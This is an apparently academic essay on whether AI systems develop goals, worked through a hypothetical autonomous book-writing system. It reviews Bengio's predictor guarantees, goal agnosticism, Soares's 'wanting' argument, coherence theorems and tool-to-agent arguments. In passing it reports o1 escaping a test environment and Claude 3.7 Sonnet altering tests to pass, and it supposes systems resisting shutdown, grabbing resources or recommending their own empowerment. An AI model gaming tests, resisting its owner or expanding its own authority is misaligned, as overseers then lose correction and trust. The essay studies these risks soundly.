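Bengio and colleagues consider harms that one mistake couldn't cause, such as escape from human control. A predictor could cause such a harm only by repeatedly underestimating the danger in a way that kept letting the same plan past the guardrail. They argue that few predictors have this pattern of errors and that training doesn't favor those that do.

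The theorem puts this in terms of two numbers. Sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same J, so that those in a band are equally far from the posterior. Before training, some fraction of the predictors in each band is dangerous, and R is the largest such fraction in any band. Training might make dangerous predictors more common within a band, and C is the largest factor by which it does so. Then, at every step of training,

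probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Once C exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. It is harder to show that C and R are small.

To show how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

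That figure depends mostly on the errors being independent, which Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't assume. A neural network answers all its questions with the same parameters, so one flaw, such as missing slow emotional harm, could produce all 10,000 errors together. They respond that a broad error tends to raise J and move the predictor into a different band. But R is the worst fraction in *any* band, so dangerous predictors would have to be rare in that band too. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

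### What has been proved and what has been tested

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior has no preference between futures that the prior treats as interchangeable | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if training can't enrich the dangerous set without limit |
| C and R are small | Supported by informal and geometric arguments; neither is directly computable in practice |
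| The predictor comes close to the posterior on the questions it will meet in use | Assumed |
| A factual statement means the same to the predictor as to the person asking | Assumed, with suggested tests |
| Nobody has selected the data so that the posterior itself steers people | Assumed |
| With the ideal posterior behind it, the guardrail keeps the total added risk acceptable | Assumed; developers must check it for each deployment |

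The accuracy argument depends heavily on the assumption that the predictor is close to the posterior. For example, Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare with enough training. With a tolerance of 0.1, unjustified confidence means that the predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. But they assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on almost all questions that users will ask, and the result follows easily from that assumption.

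The assumption about total risk matters for a machine that publishes for years, because the guardrail checks one release at a time. A chapter that slightly increases the misuse of a sedative might pass, and so might 500 more like it, even if together they do more harm than the designers would have accepted. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget spread over all releases, but leave the details to later work.

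The proposal includes no experiments. It suggests training predictors from many random starting points, sorting them by J, and searching narrow bands of J for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is. Other tests would check whether the predictor gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X".

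LawZero's 2 July announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover human misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The strongest results so far are mathematical, and the quantities that determine whether they apply to a real network are still unmeasured.

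### Building the book-writing system from these parts

On an ordinary night, the scaffold would download the forty new medical papers, and the pipeline would turn each into records of who reported what. The predictor would take these records as context and estimate the probability of statements such as "this drug lowers systolic blood pressure by at least 5 points in adults over 60". If the estimate were 0.3, a fixed rule in the scaffold could translate it into "the evidence leans against a benefit of this size". The guardrail would then check the chapter, and the scaffold would upload it.

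The predictor returns numbers, so the system needs another way to produce prose. Templates would be safe but very dull. A language model could draft each chapter while the predictor checked its sentences, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that calls an untrusted agentic model may itself be agentic, even if its predictor has no stake in outcomes. They also observe that a good predictor could generate text itself by estimating which word would come next in a document. The owner would then get roughly what a human author would have written, including the slant that the pipeline was supposed to prevent.

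The scaffold also has to decide what to read, what to ask the predictor, how much confidence it needs to state a claim without qualification, and when to publish. Bengio and colleagues require explicit criteria that people can audit. "Read every new paper in these twelve journals" meets this standard. An equally explicit instruction, "Read whatever will make the book most influential," would make the whole system goal-directed. An audit can reveal such a goal, but someone still has to remove it from the scaffold.

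The proposal also sets conditions on the use of tools such as search engines and databases. The System may use a tool only to make its answer to the current question more accurate. The predictor may take in the tool's results only as evidence, and the pipeline must process any new document first. Tool use must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the searches, its measure of success should be better prediction, as J defines it.

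Looking for a free copy of a paywalled paper fits these conditions. The planning version steps outside the text when it emails the researchers, and that step is harder to classify. The guardrail would stop the email only if it raised the risk of a harm the designers had named. Bengio and colleagues' argument excludes the design of a full agent with tools, so it covers much of the fixed-pipeline version but little of what makes the planning version useful.

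On the definitions used here, even the fixed-pipeline version would have a narrow goal, to avoid certain harms, which it would pursue only by withholding output. A guardrail that withholds a chapter because readers might harm themselves is choosing an output for its expected outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but they aim to keep that sensitivity in code that people can read and out of the predictor's parameters.

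Retraining is easier to get wrong. Suppose the owner leaves behind a script that trains two new predictors every year and keeps the one whose books got better reviews. Even if each training run followed every rule, the script would still select predictors by their effect on readers. Over enough years, it could favour predictors that shift their probabilities towards what readers like.

### Goal agnosticism

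Scientist AI needs a new kind of model. The idea of *goal agnosticism* is that ordinary language models already have much of the property Bengio wants after they learn to predict text and before they are trained on human ratings. The fullest explanation is *FAQ*, a LessWrong post.

A goal-agnostic system meets two conditions. First, nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about external world states, meaning anything outside the task of turning its input into an output. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a powerful optimiser that resists correction. Calculators and rocks both qualify, because the definition doesn't require the system to be useful.

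A text predictor given the first half of a leaflet about a vaccine will probably write a second half that takes the same side, whether the leaflet promotes the vaccine or opposes it. Each continuation favours an outcome, but that preference depends on the prompt, so it is not unconditional.

In the discussion under *FAQ*, its author distinguishes a system that performs Bayesian inference from one that *wants* to perform it. The second might use every available resource for inference, as Minsky's chess system might for chess, while the first just answers questions. A system's behaviour can thus reveal a preference that its developers never explicitly gave it.

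According to the author, training on diverse text pushes models strongly towards meeting the definition, while reinforcement learning with rare and distant rewards does not. Training on human ratings falls in between, and may leave a model close to the definition without strictly meeting it.

The author also concedes that a prompt alone can turn a goal-agnostic model into an agent. If someone asks it to continue the diary of a ruthless campaign manager, the character it produces has goals, although the same model would produce the opposing manager just as readily. A scaffold can also turn the model into an agent. Whether a system counts as goal-agnostic therefore depends on what is included in the system, and the book-writing system has to include the prompts and the code.

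Bengio trusts models trained this way less, because he thinks that imitating people can instil their drives. The two views are partly compatible. A model could have no preference that persists across all prompts, yet act as a writer who wants to please whenever the prompt looks like a request for a book. The owner of a book-writing system sends it only such requests, so in practice the preference would be present whenever the system runs.

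### Objections and replies

The objection to Shah's imitator, that predicting people means working out what would serve their goals, also applies to Bengio's predictor. The worry is that the predictor could start using this reasoning to choose answers that serve a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can assign probabilities to theories about malicious agents without becoming a malicious agent itself. If the evidence pointed to a malicious agent, an honest predictor would report a higher risk of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more.

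That reply works for the ideal posterior, which is a mathematical object. It is weaker for a trained network, which might contain a hidden process that gives sensible explanations while lowering the network's estimates on safety questions. Extracting everything a model has learned is an open problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues say their design solves only part of it, since a network may encode information that can't be put into statements. They argue that a hidden process would either show up in the explanations or need a long run of coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on C and R, which nobody has measured.

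As more documents come from AI systems, a text predictor asked to continue a paper may infer that another AI wrote it, and then predict what that AI would write next, including anything manipulative. One proposed remedy is to word prompts so that the model predicts what a human author would write, but this gets harder when the model can't distinguish human writing from AI writing.

Another objection is that accurate prediction is itself a goal, so a system that wanted to make fewer errors might try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues have a good answer for a single training run, because the dataset is fixed and no later event can reduce the predictor's error on it. Published books can still change the data for later runs, but that is a separate problem.

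In an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio summed up his approach as making AI safe by building honesty into it. Wiblin says in his introduction that, until recently, the biggest practical objection was that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now believes he can extend the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice, and they think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are advancing so fast. Even if the extension works, the result would no longer be an example of a system without goals.

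Misuse is the main worry in the debate over goal agnosticism. *FAQ* puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributes 75–80% of that risk to misuse, because a system with no preferences of its own will serve almost anyone.

A commenter there raised a danger that doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A goal-agnostic system might be far better than humans at inventing technology but only slightly more careful, and it could set off something irreversible because nothing in it cared enough to check again. The author agreed and classed this as accidental misuse, meaning that people failed to shape the system into an agent that avoids drastic steps unless it is sure of them, probably after consulting humans. The book-writing system has nobody to consult, so its owner would have to write that caution into the scaffold before leaving, perhaps as a rule that no edition may change a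 recommended dose until two independent sources agree.

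## The view that succeeding at long tasks already means wanting something

The owner's rule about doses guards against a danger the owner foresaw. A system that runs for years will also face problems nobody foresaw, and some researchers think any system that can handle them already wants something.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for this view in 2023 in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Critics had pointed out that language models showed few signs of wanting anything, and asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares answered that the models of the time were also poor at long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps and obstacles that nobody can foresee at the start. His examples were new large-scale engineering projects and a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought that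 the lack of wanting and the poor performance were more or less the same fact, so both would disappear together. He wrote that imagining AI succeeding at such tasks without more wanting was imagining a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise".

### Soares's argument

A system wants an outcome *in the behaviourist sense* if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whether or not it feels anything. In an example Soares borrowed from Yudkowsky, a blender spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start talking about this one's goals, whatever is going on inside it.

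The argument then runs as follows.

1. A long task meets obstacles that nobody can list in advance, so no fixed plan covers them all.
2. A system that reliably completes such tasks must therefore find its own way past most obstacles.
3. Its ways past them must lead back to the same result. A system that took up a new target after each setback would seldom reach the one it started with.
4. So the system keeps redirecting its behaviour towards that result, whatever gets in the way.
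5. To want a result in the behaviourist sense is to behave like this.
6. A system that reliably completes long tasks therefore wants something.

Soares had earlier supported the first step with the example of biological experiments. Each result determines what to try next, so a complete plan would need instructions for every possible series of results. If each of twenty experiments has three possible results, there are about 3.5 billion series. It is far easier to build something that can think again after each experiment.

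Long tasks also magnify small weaknesses. Suppose a project has fifty obstacles, any of which could end it. A system with a 90% chance of getting past each one would finish about one project in 200. To finish nine in ten projects, it would need a 99.8% chance at each obstacle.

Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. He expects that the more a system's success depends on revising long plans, the more consistently it will steer towards particular results. He also called the connection between succeeding at long tasks and wanting something almost tautological, and much of the dispute is about whether a claim that is almost true by definition can help predict what a machine will do.

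### A book that goes wrong three times

Suppose the book-writing system is several months into a book on back pain when it meets three obstacles.

| Obstacle | Fixed-pipeline version | Planning version |
|---|---|---|
| A journal retracts the trial on which three chapters depend | Deletes every sentence that cites the trial, because the programmer included a step for retractions | Also finds advice in chapter nine that assumes the trial's result without citing it, and rewrites it using two smaller trials |
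| A public registry lists a large trial of surgery that has ended, but nobody has published the results | Has no paper to process, so the trial never enters the book | Recognises that the missing results could bias the chapter, searches conference abstracts, and considers writing to the investigators |
| Surgeons' journals report a benefit from an operation, while physiotherapists' journals report none | Marks the conflict and favours the larger trials | Works out that one group measured pain after six weeks and the other after two years, and reorganises the chapter around that difference |

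The planning version had no instructions to make any of these repairs, and they have little in common except that each brings it back toward a finished, accurate book. Someone who knew only that the system was working toward such a book could have predicted that it would respond to the retraction, though not how. The planning version therefore wants the book in Soares's sense. It is hard to see how it could finish the book otherwise, unless the programmer happened to have expected the obstacles.

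However, the system may want only to produce a text. Soares's definition covers results of any kind, including positions on a chessboard, whereas goal-directedness, as defined here, requires an outcome outside the system's own text. The system can handle the retraction and the conflicting journals just by reading and rewriting. Only the unpublished trial gives it a reason to influence anyone, because a reply from the investigators would improve the chapter more than rereading could.

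Other obstacles, such as an expired payment card for the server, can't be overcome by revising text. To keep going for ten years whatever happened, a system would have to be able to find money. But an owner can remove that obstacle in advance with a standing order, so ten years of operation wouldn't by itself show that the system could find money.

### What the system wants may not be what anyone chose

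Soares made a second claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument. A system may need to pursue some target to succeed, but that target need not be the one its developers trained it on or its users asked for. He gave the example of early humans, who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and had many descendants as a result. The invention of birth control showed that descendants had never been their target.

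A book-writing system could go wrong in the same way. Developers might reward drafts that pass an accuracy check, and the system might come to pursue agreement among its sources, since chapters whose sources agree usually pass. Nobody would notice on most subjects, but in a book on back pain, the easiest way to get agreement would be to leave out the physiotherapists, who disagree with the other sources.

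Soares's warning follows from the two claims together. Developers who keep training for longer tasks will end up with a system that is very good at getting past obstacles and pursues a target nobody intended. When they try to switch it off, it will treat them as another obstacle to get past.

The six steps are not enough to support this conclusion. A commenter asked which obstacles a system must overcome to complete a task with probability *p*. It can fail at any set of obstacles whose combined probability is at most 1 − *p*. If an owner tries to stop only one book in a thousand, a system that stops as soon as it is told to can still finish 99.9% of its books. Success at long tasks therefore requires overcoming common obstacles, such as missing data, but not resisting an owner who seldom intervenes. Soares could reply that the skill is general, so a system that learns to get past paywalls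 and retractions will also be able to get past people. That is plausible, but the argument from long tasks doesn't establish this further claim about what training produces.

### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* makes a more cautious claim than the 2023 post did, that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will *tend* to make them want things. Here, an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts as circumstances change. The earlier definition didn't include anticipation, and adding it brings wanting closer to goal-directedness, which also depends on expected outcomes.

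*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, explains how such behaviour could develop gradually. A thermostat corrects one quantity in one way. A Sphex wasp can deal with more problems, but it famously repeats a fixed routine when an experimenter interferes. Evolution later produced animals with more general strategies for getting what they needed, because those strategies overcame more kinds of obstacles. The supplement's *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* adds that tenacity is useful even when the target is slightly wrong, as it was for prehistoric humans who pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe.

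The supplement's *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The model had trained on general puzzles, not on hacking, so the case supports the idea that skill at getting past obstacles carries over to new ones. But the exercise gave o1 its goal, so the case doesn't show that o1 had a goal of its own.

The supplement's other main example fits Soares's second claim better. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests to match its code, although its developers and users wanted working programs. A book-writing system that behaved like this might edit the passage it had extracted from a paper to agree with its draft, so that every sentence passed the accuracy check.

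The same page also cites measurements by the organisation METR showing exponential growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and argues that longer tasks require more initiative. Soares's theory didn't have this growth to explain in 2023, but the growth doesn't confirm the theory unless somebody also measures whether the systems want anything.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book on the blog Computational Complexity, concedes that a sentient AI that wanted to destroy humanity could succeed. But it questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences in the first place.

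### Can the wanting stay in the prompt?

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that a system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. The test is to ask the same system which action would produce the most Y. If it plans equally well for Y, whoever asks the question decides what its skill is used for.

Another participant saw no important difference between asking such a question once and asking it again after every surprise. A scaffold could show a model the current manuscript each morning and ask for the best next step towards an accurate book. The model would answer and stop. After the retraction, it would receive a different manuscript and give a different answer. Together, the answers could overcome all three obstacles, although no single answer would require an aim that lasted longer than a few minutes.

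Soares's defenders can accept this and say that the combined system wants the book, even if the model doesn't. Proponents of goal agnosticism draw the same distinction between a model and the scaffold built around it. One commenter described how the combined system could become dangerous without any change in the model's preferences. Scaffolds that let the model handle more obstacles itself work better on harder problems, so developers would gradually give the system more freedom to act.

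Christiano's main complaint was that the argument changes the meaning of "want" halfway through, which he called a sleight of hand. If any system that completes a long task wanted, by definition, to complete it, then many harmless systems want things. But the claim that a system with wants will undermine safety tests depends on the system having wants that people can't control, and people can replace a want that comes from a prompt by changing the prompt.

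The complaint is fair, though it gives less protection when nobody is supervising. The owner of the book-writing system may not look at the prompt for ten years, and an unwise instruction could guide every edition in the meantime. Christiano's point does establish that the owner could come back and change it. A system whose aim comes entirely from a text file has no reason of its own to guard the file, unless keeping the instructions unchanged is the best way to carry them out. That might be true of "Make sure that accurate books keep appearing", but not of "Write the next chapter".

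### Wants with a limited range

Chess programs are an awkward case for Soares because they plan far ahead and can handle almost any reply. He thinks such a program wants to win, at least a little, since it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. A commenter objected that the program does nothing if somebody flips the board over, because it doesn't model the room where the game is being played. If the program doesn't want to win, then planning doesn't require wanting. If it does, then knowing that a machine wants something is little help in predicting how it will behave in the real world.

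A better question is how far a want extends. The chess program's want extends only to positions on the board. A book-writing system's want could be limited in a similar way to drafts and sources, if its model of the task contained nothing else. This is harder to arrange than in chess, where programmers write down every legal move. A system that reads medical papers will read about editors, funding bodies and computer networks, and it could come to see any of them as a means to a better book.

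A system with a limited range can also have effects outside it. In a discussion of Shah's work, one participant imagined a learned chess program that controls how widely it searches. A very wide search uses up the computer's memory, so the operating system closes other programs. The chess program then has more memory, evaluates positions better and wins more often, so training reinforces wide searches early in the game. It would have learned to take resources from other programs without having any information about them. This is a thought experiment, but a book-writing system that shared its server with other programs could develop similar behavior.

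Human wants raise a different doubt. One commenter compared many of them to an apple-pie business, which forms while pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without trying to survive. Someone may love a sport for years and then lose interest. Another commenter replied that such wants serve deeper, lasting ones, such as status and family. If both are right, the planning version might want the book only until the chapter is finished, but it would still be unclear what deeper want the book serves.

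### The bet on novels

A commenter under Soares's post asked for predictions that could separate his theory from its rivals, and offered some. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be either people who didn't know which novel was which or language models that agreed with people at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI could write such novels, the commenter was 85% confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, for a combined probability of about 60%.

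The commenter argued that writing a book with foreshadowing doesn't require a goal that the system carries from one situation to the next. They expected most real agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan, carry it out and review the result.

Another participant objected that nobody had defined "tool-like" or said how to measure it, and that this was almost the whole disagreement. They compared the difference between tools and agents to that between living and non-living matter, and thought researchers would need many more scientific insights to draw the line precisely enough for a bet.

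The commenter answered that people could judge a bet without a formal definition. The bettors could ask a random sample of AI researchers how strongly a system seemed to want things, and leave unclear cases unresolved. The commenter also asked what Soares had observed in GPT that led him to think it didn't want things. This was a good question, because Soares's claim that wanting and long-task ability go together assumes that someone can recognise a lack of wanting. Such a person should also be able to recognise it in a machine that has written a novel.

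Nobody appears to have published a verdict since the date passed. The nearest evidence is about flash fiction. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* reports that AI can apparently outperform professional writers at it, at least for undiscerning readers. But the paper attributes this mostly to the poor quality of the professionals' stories, and notes that flash fiction requires very different skills from novels.

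Even a clear victory for the AI novels would have been a weak test of Soares's mechanism, although he had named a book series as an example. A novelist who needs a clue in chapter two can go back and insert it, and the plot doesn't have to match anything outside the manuscript. Writing an accurate science book is a better test, because new evidence can show that a chapter is wrong after the system has written others that depend on it.

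### What the expected-utility theorem assumes

Soares's case rests on what difficult tasks demand. Another line of argument starts from mathematics and concludes that any sufficiently intelligent system will act as if it were maximising something. Its best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over *lotteries*, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. It assumes that these preferences satisfy four conditions:

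- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

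If all four hold, there is a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome x a number u(x), such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(x) u(x) > Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that each lottery gives to x. For example, let an excellent chapter have utility 1, an adequate one 0.6 and a ruined one 0. A rewrite with an even chance of excellence or ruin has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent keeps its adequate chapter.

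The numbers summarise preferences the agent already has but don't explain why it has them. The theorem allows those preferences to be about anything. In a world without chance, where every choice leads to a known outcome, it requires little more than that the preferences form a consistent ranking. Shah pointed out that nobody would infer from a consistent ranking alone that a machine was going to take over the world.

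*Coherence arguments* try to show that intelligent agents will satisfy such conditions because agents that violate them lose out. Suppose a system prefers version A of a chapter to version B, B to C, and C to A, and will spend a dollar of computing time on each improvement. It replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A, spending three dollars to return to the version it started with. A system much more intelligent than humans would presumably avoid any such waste that humans could notice, so it should look to them like a maximiser of expected utility.

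### Shah's construction

Shah showed that looking like such a maximiser is no achievement. Take any *policy* π, a rule that gives an action for every possible sequence of past observations and actions. Now define a utility function over complete histories h:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which a system follows π and 0 to all others. A system that follows π always gets 1, the maximum, so it maximises expected utility whatever π is. A backup program maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it copies the changed files every night. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to histories with exactly those twitches, and nobody can cheat it by offering trades, because it doesn't trade.

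The function has to score whole histories. If it gave a separate point for each correct action, a system might depart from π once to avoid being switched off, and then collect points for many more correct actions. Scoring the entire history removes that incentive, since one departure reduces the score to 0.

All three versions of the book-writing system maximise some utility function in this sense, including the fixed-pipeline version when it logs an error and moves on. The theorem alone therefore can't show that any of them cares what readers believe. Shah denied only that intelligence plus the theorem was enough to establish that a system is goal-directed. He left room for arguments with an extra premise, such as that people will choose to build goal-directed systems.

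The construction wouldn't work if utility depended only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on the actions that led to it. A critic suggested this restriction because it captures the kind of goal people worry about. Shah replied that he would first want a reason to assume an AI has preferences over states of the world. A program that checks sentences could meet its standard perfectly without such preferences.

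### Replies to Shah

Some critics thought Shah was refuting a claim that nobody had made. On one reading, Yudkowsky had argued only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it will pursue its goals as an expected-utility maximiser. Shah replied that readers had taken the argument to make the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky intended. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, agreed that Shah's reasoning was technically sound but thought it overlooked an important connection between coherence and goals. Formal measures of goal-directedness are attempts to capture that connection.

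Katja Grace gave a more damaging reply in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. A system is also coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't show that it is coherent by inventing a utility function to fit its behaviour. If a book-writing system prefers recent trials to old reviews but keeps citing the reviews, Shah could write down a function that rewards citing them, but the system would still be failing by its own standard and would do better to change.

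The pressure Grace describes acts only on systems that already have goals they can fail to achieve. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that some possible systems may have no preferences of the relevant kind, and that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. So her reply explains how weak goals might grow stronger, but not how a system without goals would acquire any.

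Another reply is that developers don't pick utility functions at random. Reinforcement learning grades a system on later results, so it removes policies that spend money going round in circles, along with any odd preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect agents from such training. However, as one of Shah's defenders pointed out, it is also the premise Shah said was missing. The full argument needs to show that outcomes matter to the system, and then that a very capable system to which outcomes matter will seek power. Training on outcomes can supply the first part, but the theorem can't.

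*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that the theorems people cite don't establish what coherence arguments need, and that the mistake had gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Completeness is the condition most open to doubt, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assume it. A system violates completeness if it has no preference between a chapter on surgery and a chapter on exercise, and still has none after somebody adds a helpful diagram to the surgery chapter. An indifferent system would now prefer the surgery chapter. A system with incomplete preferences could avoid the costly circle by never accepting anything worse than an option it had already given up.

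One commenter under Thornley's post found this unconvincing, writing that theorems about coherence plainly exist and that completeness seems a reasonable assumption. The commenter challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that had incomplete preferences and didn't behave stupidly. This challenge moves the dispute from pure mathematics to which systems will be useful. The dispute was still unresolved in 2024, when the question *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* appeared on LessWrong, under *Coherence Arguments*.

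### What follows for the three versions

Soares's argument mostly doesn't apply to the fixed-pipeline version, because running for a long time isn't the same as doing a long task. Ten years of operation are thousands of short jobs, and the programmer has already decided what to do when one fails. If the system misses a paper tonight, it can still process tomorrow's papers normally. The argument does imply a limit on quality, since this version should struggle with a book whose chapters depend on one another, especially after a retraction. An owner could raise that limit by adding a step such as "repair the book", but that would give the model a long task and start to turn the design into the planning version.

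Soares's argument works best against the planning version. If that version reliably finishes good books despite unforeseen obstacles, it wants those books in the behaviourist sense, and calling it a mere procedure misdescribes how it succeeds. Whether it also pursues outcomes depends on how often the best way past an obstacle involves other people, and on whether the system is free to take that route. A planning version that can only read and write faces the same retraction as one with an email account and a budget, but has far fewer ways to respond. The argument doesn't show that either would resist its owner.

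If the outcome-trained version kept selling well through changes nobody foresaw, that would suggest it was using a model of buyers rather than habit. Grace's pressure would then also apply, since a system that prefers higher sales loses some sales whenever its choices conflict with one another. Shah's construction gives no reassurance here, because the developers themselves supplied the premise about outcomes.

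## The view that tools will be turned into agents

Someone can agree that the fixed-pipeline version has no goals and still expect that such systems won't last, because somebody will have a reason to give them goals. The three separate arguments for this view concern competition, what planners recommend, and how little code it takes to turn a planner into an agent.

### Choosing makes a system better at its job

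In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument is that waiting for a human to approve a tool's output takes too long. Suppose a book-writing system drafts a chapter in an hour and an editor takes two days to approve it. Removing the editor would save 48 hours, compared with 54 minutes from making the software ten times faster. Gwern adds that people eventually stop being useful as checks. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

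The argument so far supports autonomy, but not goals. The book-writing system already works without an editor, and it didn't need a goal to do so. The commercial case for goals is that customers want results more than advice. Gwern's example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead author of that work called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said that it could lead users towards a different state instead of offering them familiar content. A publisher who heard this would be tempted by a book-writing system trained on outcomes.

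Gwern's claim about intelligence is more surprising, because it applies even to a system whose only job is to give correct answers. Suppose a drug works above some dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams, and each trial reveals only whether one dose works. A system that only reads about doses researchers happened to test may need around a thousand trials to find the threshold to the nearest milligram. A system that chooses the doses can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about ten trials. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result for a toy problem, where choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Real trials are noisy, so the gain would be smaller, but trials that adapt to their results can often stop with a fraction of the usual number of patients.

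A book-writing system could get part of this gain just by choosing what to read. If forty papers arrive and it has time to study ten, it can skip the twelfth confirmation of a settled result and read the trial that bears on an open dispute. This choice affects only what the system knows. But if nobody has tested the most informative dose, the system would have to ask a laboratory or a funding body for a new trial. Which studies get funded is an outcome, so a system that chose its requests to bring about the trials it needed would be goal-directed.

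Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and he concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The proof also covers only success at the task, not the harm a bad email to a laboratory might do to the owner.

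He counts almost any choice as agency, so his evidence covers a wider range of systems than his conclusion suggests. His examples include networks that choose which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, or which training examples to use next. None of these choices requires a preference about the outside world. He also lists networks that users reward for useful results, which do resemble the outcome-trained version. Much of the learning argument therefore supports systems that direct their own reading, and only its last steps support systems that pursue outcomes.

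### When the best plan is to promote the planner

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that tools may be turned into agents even without competition. A user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the user controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the user has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A less explicit plan might copy the tool's software into another design, or have the user consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

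Suppose the owner asks the planning version how to cover rare diseases well for the next ten years. It gives a score of 60 to hiring a specialist, 70 to subscribing to more journals, and 90 to giving itself a budget and standing authority to commission reviews. It can rank the third plan highest without any desire for promotion. If it had permission to change its own scaffold and spend money, and nobody was there to read the list and refuse, it could adopt the plan the same night.

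The argument hardly applies to a system that summarises papers, because such a system chooses among summaries. When the fixed-pipeline version lists the claims in a drug trial, "give this system a budget" isn't a candidate unless the paper contains it. Armstrong's result requires a search over actions in the world, including actions that use the system itself.

Commenters proposed instructing the tool to do one finite thing and stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be to make the tool an agent. One commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another pointed out that Google has drastically narrowed the search to a particular kind of journey, and that narrowing a search safely is the hard problem. The risk therefore grows with the range of plans the system can consider, and a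 planner that can only reorder chapters cannot recommend that it be made an agent.

Armstrong's point about attractive summaries applies here too. A tool that scores plans by their chance of success might give this plan a friendlier label than "make me an agent". Drexler's rule of scoring options by their value if adopted would remove the reward for the false label. But the plan would stay at the top of the list, because the score would ignore the chance that people object. As long as the owner reads the proposal, an accurate description of a dangerous plan is much better than a disguised one.

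Another commenter doubted that a planner would recommend an agent, since agents are harder to predict than tools, even for another AI. It might instead create more tools and make sure that they obeyed. Armstrong said that he could show the result in a toy set-up, but that working out how far it applied to realistic systems would take much longer.

### Turning a planner into an agent with a loop

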